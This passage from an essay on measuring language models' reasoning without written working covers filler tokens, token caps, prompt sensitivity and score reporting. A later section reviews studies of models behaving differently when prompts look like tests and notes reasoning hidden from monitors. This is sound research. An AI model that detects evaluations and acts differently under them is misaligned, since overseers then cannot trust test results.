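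The correction also has to cover the comparisons that separate the explanations. To test whether padding helps more after the question than before it, the tester should compare the two padded conditions directly, again with McNemar's test. A p-value of 0.03 for padding after the question and 0.08 for padding before it would not show that only the first works, because the two gains may be almost equal.

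### The dispute over compute-only explanations

Even a gain that passes all these tests may not be well described as "more compute". Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three accounts of how language models reason. In one, the reasoning happens mainly in the model's changing hidden states, and the written text shows only part of it. In another, it happens mainly in the written text. In the third, the compute-only account, most gains come from additional serial computation, whether the model uses it for text, search or hidden states.

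Wang accepts that extra computation often helps, but considers the compute-only account too coarse. It can explain why a larger budget improves answers, but not why particular internal states predict whether an answer will be right, or why changing those states changes the answer. Wang also objects that the account predicts very little if we can attribute every gain to extra computation afterwards.

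Wang proposes deciding between the accounts by comparing a baseline with five other conditions. One changes a meaningful step in the written reasoning, and another makes a change that uses the same amount of computation but lacks that meaning. Two more test a targeted intervention and a sham one on the internal states. The last only adds computation. If it recovers most of the gains from the targeted changes, that would favor the compute-only account.

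Wang then compared the best available methods of each kind in three models, using equal amounts of computation. Methods that act on internal states did best on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school maths problems, by 1.9 points. Methods based on written text did best on HotpotQA, by 2.3 points, and methods that add computation did best on harder maths problems, by 3.4 points. No kind was clearly best on a programming benchmark. Disabling the internal states that Wang had identified as important on GSM8K-Platinum lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a matched sham intervention did. Wang concludes that researchers should study internal states by default, but allows that the other accounts fit some tasks better.

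These results support Wang less than they appear to. The HotpotQA test counted a written plan as part of success, which favored text-based methods. The margins are small and depend on the quality of the available methods of each kind. Wang also relies partly on He and colleagues' finding that raising an internal feature improves accuracy, but that evidence is ambiguous because the change also led Llama-3.1-8B to write out its working.

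Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The best one available is probably that explanations based on computation and on internal states are compatible, because a model has to compute its internal states. The claim that filler helped through extra computation can mean that the additional positions let the model work out values it needed. This claim could turn out to be false, because it predicts that filler placed before the question won't help, that different kinds of filler will work about equally well, and that longer filler will help more, up to a point. DeepSeek V3 mostly behaves this way, and its intermediate values can be read at the filler dots. Evidence about particular internal states then supports the claim that the model used the extra computation.

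Wang's objection does hold against an account that only counts operations. Fillers of the same length take the same amount of arithmetic, yet scrambled filler helped DeepSeek V3 less than ordered filler, and some fillers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy. More computation can even make answers worse when the model reasons in writing. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) found this for R1 beyond a certain length of reasoning.

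Wang's version of the compute-only account also fits filler poorly because it is about serial computation. Wang counts Pfau and colleagues' results with dots as evidence for it, but dots add almost entirely parallel computation. Filler can therefore improve results by adding computation without supporting Wang's claim about serial steps.

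## Whether prompt effects distort short-reasoning scores

A prompt that adds no information about a problem can change how many problems a model solves, so short-reasoning scores may tell us less about models than they seem to. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People read a short-reasoning score as a property of the model, such as how much it can work out in one forward pass.
2. Features of the prompt that add no information about the problem change the score.
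3. They change it by different amounts for different models and tasks.
4. Comparisons between models, and trends over time, are therefore biased.

The results on filler tokens and repeated questions establish step 2 for some models. The other steps are less certain, and step 4 depends on why the scores change.

### What testers take a score to measure

Kurtulush capped most answers at 32 tokens, called this the "single-pass condition", and interpreted low scores as evidence of a limit on how much serial computation a model can do internally.

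Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, tried to measure "reasoning leaps", the inferences a model makes internally between one token and the next. In their benchmark, the model shows its answer by the language it replies in. In one item, it must respond in, say, German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. An unrelated task follows, and a program checks the language of the reply, which is limited to ten tokens. The 4,000 items cover eight kinds of reasoning, from arithmetic to social situations. Of the 18 models, GPT-4.5 scored highest, with about 75% correct, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, with 11.5%.

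The items in this benchmark are in English, but the correct reply is always in another language. The score therefore depends on both how well a model reasons and how readily it switches languages. A model that chose between the two languages at random would score about 50%. Llama 4 Scout scored 11.5%, which is too far below that for failed reasoning to be the whole explanation. It probably stayed in English most of the time.

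Hagendorff and Fabi also ran 800 items on which English was the correct reply language, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this as evidence that the models weren't switching languages whenever an item mentioned another one. That seems right, but a model that always replied in English would have scored 100% on these items, so the control doesn't remove the effect of the preference for English from the main scores.

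Using both sets of items would remove this distortion. Suppose model A switches languages on 75% of the items where it should and on 30% of those where it shouldn't, while model B switches on 50% and 11.5%. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.2, so they distinguish the two cases equally well, but A would score 75% on the main benchmark and B only 50%.

Hagendorff and Fabi use the scores to suggest that mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek V3 do worse because they use fewer parameters per token. But a stronger tendency to reply in the language of the prompt could produce the same result.

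Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses short-reasoning scores on 43 benchmarks to estimate a trend across 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The trend is in the *time horizon*, which is the typical time people need for tasks that a model gets right 50% of the time without written reasoning. The time horizon is about three minutes for frontier models like GPT-5.5 and has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

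Short-reasoning scores probably reflect something real about the models. Kurtulush cites an experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on school maths. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Training had made the answer-only format familiar, so an awkward prompt can't explain the lower score. But scores also depend on how the tester asks, so a real limit can be hard to express as a single number.

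### What a 32-token cap cuts off

A 32-token cap would cut off the 60-token derivation for (38 + 47) × 6 at "Now we can take that result and multiply", after the model has written 85 but before it reaches 510. A program that takes the last number in the reply as the answer would extract 85 and mark it wrong. The 15-token derivation fits under the cap, so the program would mark it right.

The cap therefore penalises wordy working but not terse working, even though both contain the same two calculations. Suppose a model gets 25% of problems right when it answers at once and 90% when it works them out, and that it writes out its working on a fifth of the problems despite being told to answer directly. If that working is too long for the cap, the model scores 0.8 × 25 = 20%. If it is short enough, the model scores 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 38%. A prompt that only made the model terser could add 18 points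 without changing what it can do in one pass.

Kurtulush gives three reasons to think that the cap isn't simply too short for an answer:

- Models score 68% to 95% on the multiple-choice benchmarks under the same cap.
- The gain from written reasoning rises with the serial depth assigned to each benchmark.
- On the programming benchmark, written reasoning helped Qwen-2.5-32B by 23.2 points and hurt Qwen-2.5-7B by 28.7, although the cap was the same for both.

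The evidence against truncation is weaker than it looks. A model is more likely to start writing steps on a maths problem than on a multiple-choice question, so success on multiple-choice questions doesn't rule out truncation on maths. Deeper problems also tend to need longer derivations, so truncation would produce the same link with depth. The programming benchmark had a cap of 256 tokens, so its results don't show what happens with a cap of 32.

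The number of unreadable replies is better evidence about truncation. Outside the programming benchmark, only 44 of 9,600 capped replies lacked an answer that the scoring program could read. On MATH, the program looks for a boxed answer, and a derivation cut off halfway wouldn't have one yet. Even if all 44 came from the 2,400 MATH replies, they would be less than 2% of that group. Truncation was probably rare on MATH, unless the program had some other way to find an answer.

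The same check is less useful for GSM8K, where any number in a truncated reply could be mistaken for an answer. The check also can't detect brief working that fits within the token limit and raises the score. The simplest remedy is to count the tokens in each reply and report how many replies reached the limit.

The models Kurtulush tested follow instructions fairly well and have no hidden reasoning phase. The study excludes reasoning models. An output cap could severely distort their scores, because some write long reasoning even when told to give only the answer, as Phi-4 Mini Reasoning did.

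### How unevenly prompts affect models and tasks

Some prompt changes have little effect on accuracy. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model at three stages of training with instructions to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more. Across 5,000 reactions with eight attempts each, no instruction improved accuracy at any stage, and none changed it by more than 1.03 points. Four of the nine effects, all losses, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the model could reason in writing, which may have offset much of any effect the wording had.

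Filler has larger effects, and they differ between models. On the systems of equations in *Reading Between the Dots*, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%, widening DeepSeek V3's lead from 12.7 points to 24.6.

Percentage points can mislead here because gains are harder to make near 0% and 100% than in the middle. The odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), allow for this. The ratio of DeepSeek V3's odds to Kimi K2's was

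$$\frac{0.311/0.689}{0.184/0.816} \approx 2.0 \;\text{ without filler and }\; \frac{0.610/0.390}{0.364/0.636} \approx 2.7 \;\text{ with it}$$

If filler had multiplied Kimi K2's odds of a correct answer by the same factor as DeepSeek V3's, Kimi K2 would have reached about 43.9% and the gap would have been 17.1 points. So more than a third of the growth in the gap comes from measuring it in percentage points, and the rest comes from filler raising DeepSeek V3's odds by a larger factor. The second part is uncertain, because with 800 questions per score, and treating the four scores as independent, the change in the odds ratio is only about two standard errors from zero.

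The same calculation for all three tasks that both models took gives a mixed picture:

| Task | Model ahead | Lead without filler | Lead with filler | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 12.7 points | 24.6 points | 2.0 → 2.7 |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 6.2 points | 11.5 points | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 8 points | 5 points | 1.4 → 1.3 |

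Filler widened the gap between the two models' scores on two tasks and narrowed it on one, but the same model stayed ahead each time. Kimi K2 was tested on easier equations, so the gaps on the equations don't rank the two models. They do show how much the apparent gap between models can depend on about 100 tokens without content.

The same instruction can raise one model's score and lower another's. *PROOF* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 18 deployed models with the answer options held fixed. Asking for a concise answer lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 26.5 points and raised Granite-3.3-8B's by 14.8, so the difference between their scores shifted by over 41 points. These are the most extreme results across 18 models and nine wordings, and a typical pair would shift much less. Every wording tested the same facts, and asking for brevity is unlikely to have changed which facts either model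 had learned. Some of the change probably came from how the models expressed or chose their answers.

Formatting can have equally uneven effects. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* examined a cybersecurity test whose prompt contained a placeholder marking where the answer should go. Four of the ten models misread it. Two mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder. Comparing the ten models on the original prompt would therefore have shown mainly which ones could handle the placeholder.

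According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), even when a model's average score is stable, extra context helps it on some questions and hurts it on others, and the affected questions largely differ from model to model. A stable average on one set of questions therefore doesn't guarantee a stable average on another, because the second set may contain more of the questions where extra context hurts that model.

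### When uneven effects bias a comparison

Suppose a model m scores s under prompt p. We can split this score into the model's average over all the prompts we care about, an effect that the prompt has on every model, and an effect that is specific to the pair:

$$s_{m,p} = a_m + b_p + c_{m,p}$$

If two models answer under the same prompt, the shared effect b cancels and the difference between their scores is

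$$s_{1,p} - s_{2,p} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1,p} - c_{2,p})$$

A prompt distorts a comparison between models only if it changes some models' scores more than others, so the argument depends on step 3. A prompt that raises every model's score by ten points leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Using more questions doesn't reduce the error from prompt effects. Suppose these effects have a standard deviation of 5 points for each model. The choice of prompt then adds an error of about 7.1 points to the difference between two models' scores. With 1,000 questions and scores near 50%, the choice of questions adds only about 2.2 points. Using 4,000 questions cuts the question error to 1.1 points but doesn't change the prompt error. Averaging over ten independently written prompts reduces the prompt error to 2.2 points.

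If the tester picks a prompt without regard to how any model does on it, this error is equally likely to favour either model, so it makes a single comparison unreliable but doesn't bias it. The comparison is biased if the choice of prompt favours one model, for instance when a developer tunes a prompt on its own model and then uses it for every model. Step 4 is therefore slightly too strong, because uneven effects don't always bias a comparison.

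Large leads between models usually remain when the prompt changes, but small ones can easily reverse. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 was 25 points ahead of GPT-4.1 without filler and about 30 points ahead with it. In Zhang and Zhang's comparison of written styles, Qwen 2.5 7B beat Phi-4 Mini Reasoning by five questions out of 120 when the prompt asked for full steps, but lost by 42 when it asked for terse drafts. Both styles included written reasoning, so this isn't a short-reasoning test, but it shows that one instruction can change which model scores higher.

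A prompt effect of a given size distorts a trend over several years less than a trend over one year. In Redwood Research's data, the time horizon doubles every year from 2019 to 2026, which multiplies it by 2⁷, or 128. Suppose a different prompt would raise the newest model's horizon by 30% and leave GPT-2's unchanged. The total increase would then be about 166-fold, and the doubling time would fall from 12 months to 11.4. If the newer of two models released a year apart got the same 30%, its horizon would be 2.6 times the older one's instead of twice as long, and the doubling time would fall from 12 months to 8.7.

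Whether the difference is a bias depends on its cause. Filler seems to help some newer models because they can compute at the extra positions, which GPT-4.1 apparently can't do. If the test is meant to measure how much a model can work out without writing, the larger gain should count toward the score, and a prompt without filler understates the newer model's progress. A gain from avoiding a confusing placeholder shouldn't count, because it has nothing to do with reasoning. The argument that prompts bias scores is therefore stronger for effects of format and preference than for effects that come from useful computation.

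The lowest effort setting also differs between models. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words like "some", thinking could be turned off in Claude Opus 4.8, but the lowest setting was minimal effort for GPT-5 and low effort for o4-mini. Two models at their lowest settings may therefore write very different amounts of reasoning. Averaging over many prompt wordings doesn't correct for this, because the difference comes from the setting.

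### Wording that sounds like a test

Short-reasoning prompts often look like exam papers, with numbered options, sample questions and a final "Answer:". A model might behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Most research on this possibility measures refusals or compliance with harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave models the same task framed as an evaluation, as real use or neutrally, with several paraphrases of each framing. Its pilot covered five instruction-tuned models from four families. OLMo-3-Instruct refused more often under the evaluation framing than under the real-use framing, and no other family did. The base version of OLMo-3, before instruction training, showed the opposite pattern, so the effect of test-like wording can change direction between stages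 of a model's training.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a larger experiment that presented harmful requests to 35 models under different framings. Compliance changed significantly in 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing when a language model judged the responses, but in only one when a keyword search was used. Framings that stressed grading or real consequences generally lowered compliance, while hypothetical ones raised it in a few mid-sized base models. Changes in 15% of combinations are enough to matter in a comparison, but the number detected depended heavily on the scoring method.

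The same paper reports that rewording questions from a benchmark of situational awareness changed accuracy sharply, but not in a consistent direction. These questions are about the model's own situation, including whether someone is testing it, so their wording is closely tied to their content. An arithmetic problem such as (38 + 47) × 6 has no such connection to the wording around it, so test-like wording might not affect accuracy on it.

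Prompts may affect models less in an immediate-answer test than when the models can reason in writing. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared thinking and ordinary versions of three models on 240 prompts, half of them in a research style. The thinking versions identified tests more often, by 9.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 30.8 for Qwen3-80B. If written reasoning helps a model notice a test, removing it should weaken any effect that depends on noticing. But the two versions of each model also differ in training, so written reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

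Sensitivity to format could also explain results that look like awareness of testing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format and type of text separately. Simple classifiers meant to detect this awareness in a model's internal states mostly responded to the structured layout of benchmark questions, and they failed on free-form prompts. The distinction may not matter much for interpreting a maths score, because a change in accuracy caused by an exam layout is a prompt effect whether or not the model represents the situation as a test.

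The clearest risk for short-reasoning scores is that test-like wording changes how much a model writes. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more reasoning when the prompt resembled a formal evaluation. At a low effort setting, the model would then reason more than the tester intended and probably score higher. A token cap would instead cut off more answers and lower the score. Both effects could occur even if the wording had no effect on any single forward pass. Forcing an immediate answer removes this problem.

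### Which score to report

The best score over many prompts is a suitable measure of a model's *capability ceiling*, the most it can do without written reasoning. A score from one prompt is a lower bound on that ceiling, and it remains valid even though prompt effects make it less tight. Redwood Research recommends that AI companies track time horizons as a lower bound on how much a model could reason without revealing it to a monitor. In its post on questions that chain two or three facts, Redwood Research also discloses that the main scores come from prompts with filler.

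A prompt used to estimate a model's ceiling must still prevent written reasoning. If the only restriction is a token cap, a search over prompts could find the wording that fits the most written reasoning into 32 tokens. The tester must also confirm the best prompt on new questions.

Models' best scores across prompts are a poor basis for ranking them unless every model gets the same prompt search. Suppose a model's scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and no prompt is expected in advance to do better than another. The best of five independent prompts would score about 3.5 points above the average, and the best of 50 about 6.7. A company that tried 50 prompts on its own model and five on a competitor's would give its own model an advantage of over three points.

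Testing with a prompt typical of real use makes sense when choosing a model for a particular job. A company that wants one-word labels for customer emails should test models with the prompt it plans to use. If it won't add filler, it doesn't need to know whether filler would help. The resulting score is weak evidence of general ability. There may also be no typical prompt for maths problems answered without working, because most users would let the model reason.

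For ranking models, a range of scores over a fixed set of prompts is better. *TypedBench* (2026), for example, uses a standard wording, five paraphrases written by people, and versions with explicit criteria, and reports the median, lowest and highest accuracy across them. It reports results for deliberately misleading wordings separately, so they don't widen this range. The researchers fixed all the wordings before the evaluation, so they couldn't add or drop any after seeing the scores.

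The definition of the range matters a great deal. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword problems from three benchmarks, with an average of 20 accepted rewordings per problem. For each of eight models, they report the share of problems it got right under every wording and the share it got right under at least one. On GSM8K, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 38.2% by the first measure and 99.2% by the second. The average gap between the two measures was 74.7 points. The models could write out their reasoning, so these aren't short-reasoning scores, but testers could score short-reasoning tests the same way.

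This range is much wider than the range of scores from single prompts. A model that guessed at random among four options would score close to 25% with any one prompt. With 20 wordings, it would answer 99.7% of questions (1 − 0.75²⁰) correctly at least once and almost none correctly all 20 times, so the range would run from about 0% to nearly 100%. Thakur and colleagues removed sampling noise by always taking the most likely token, but a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability can still switch between them when a few words change.

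The two counts can also rank models differently. On the hardest maths set, Phi-4 led Granite-3.3-8B by 58.8% to 43.8% with the original wording. Under the generous count, Granite led by 85.8% to 83.6%, a difference within the margin of error. A model gets credit under the generous count for being right only occasionally, so the count is unsuitable for ranking models or estimating the highest score they could reach. No single prompt would reach that score, because the wording that works differs from problem to problem and the tester needs the correct answers to find it.

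A range of whole-prompt scores avoids this, but testers should still compare models prompt by prompt. If one model scores 40%, 50% and 60% under three prompts and another scores 35%, 45% and 55%, their ranges overlap, yet the first model leads by five points under every prompt. For ranking models, the average lead and the share of prompts under which each model leads are more useful than the ranges.

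The prompts in the set also have to test the same thing. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five variants for its multiple-choice reasoning questions. One asks for only the letter, another puts the instruction first, and another adds three sample questions, but a fourth asks the model to think step by step within 256 tokens. The range of scores across all five would combine the effect of wording with the effect of written reasoning, and the step-by-step variant does not belong in a short-reasoning score.

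Wang and Heckel (2026) adapt each model to the test before scoring it, using a method based on reinforcement learning. This largely removes the gap between fine-tuned models and their base versions on reasoning tasks. They infer that many reported gains from training reflect familiarity with the type of task rather than better reasoning. Adapting models first could help with short-reasoning tests, where some models may be less used to answering at once. However, it requires access to the model's training, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, and it measures how a model can perform after adaptation rather than how it performs now.

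All of these rules depend on what testers disclose. *Entertain, then Cancel* prints a complete prompt for each of its formats, including any text placed at the start of the model's reply, so another researcher could repeat the test exactly. An effort label alone gives much less information. Anthropic corrected one such label in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication, because Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at "high" effort, not "max". The highest setting therefore isn't always the best, and readers can't learn from a setting's name how the tester worded the task.

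Readers can interpret a short-reasoning score only if they know the full prompt, including the sample questions and any text that opens the reply. They also need to know the token limit, how many replies reached it, and how the tester handled replies that contained reasoning. If the score is the best from several prompts, they need to know how many were tried, because 51% is a different result after 200 attempts than after two.
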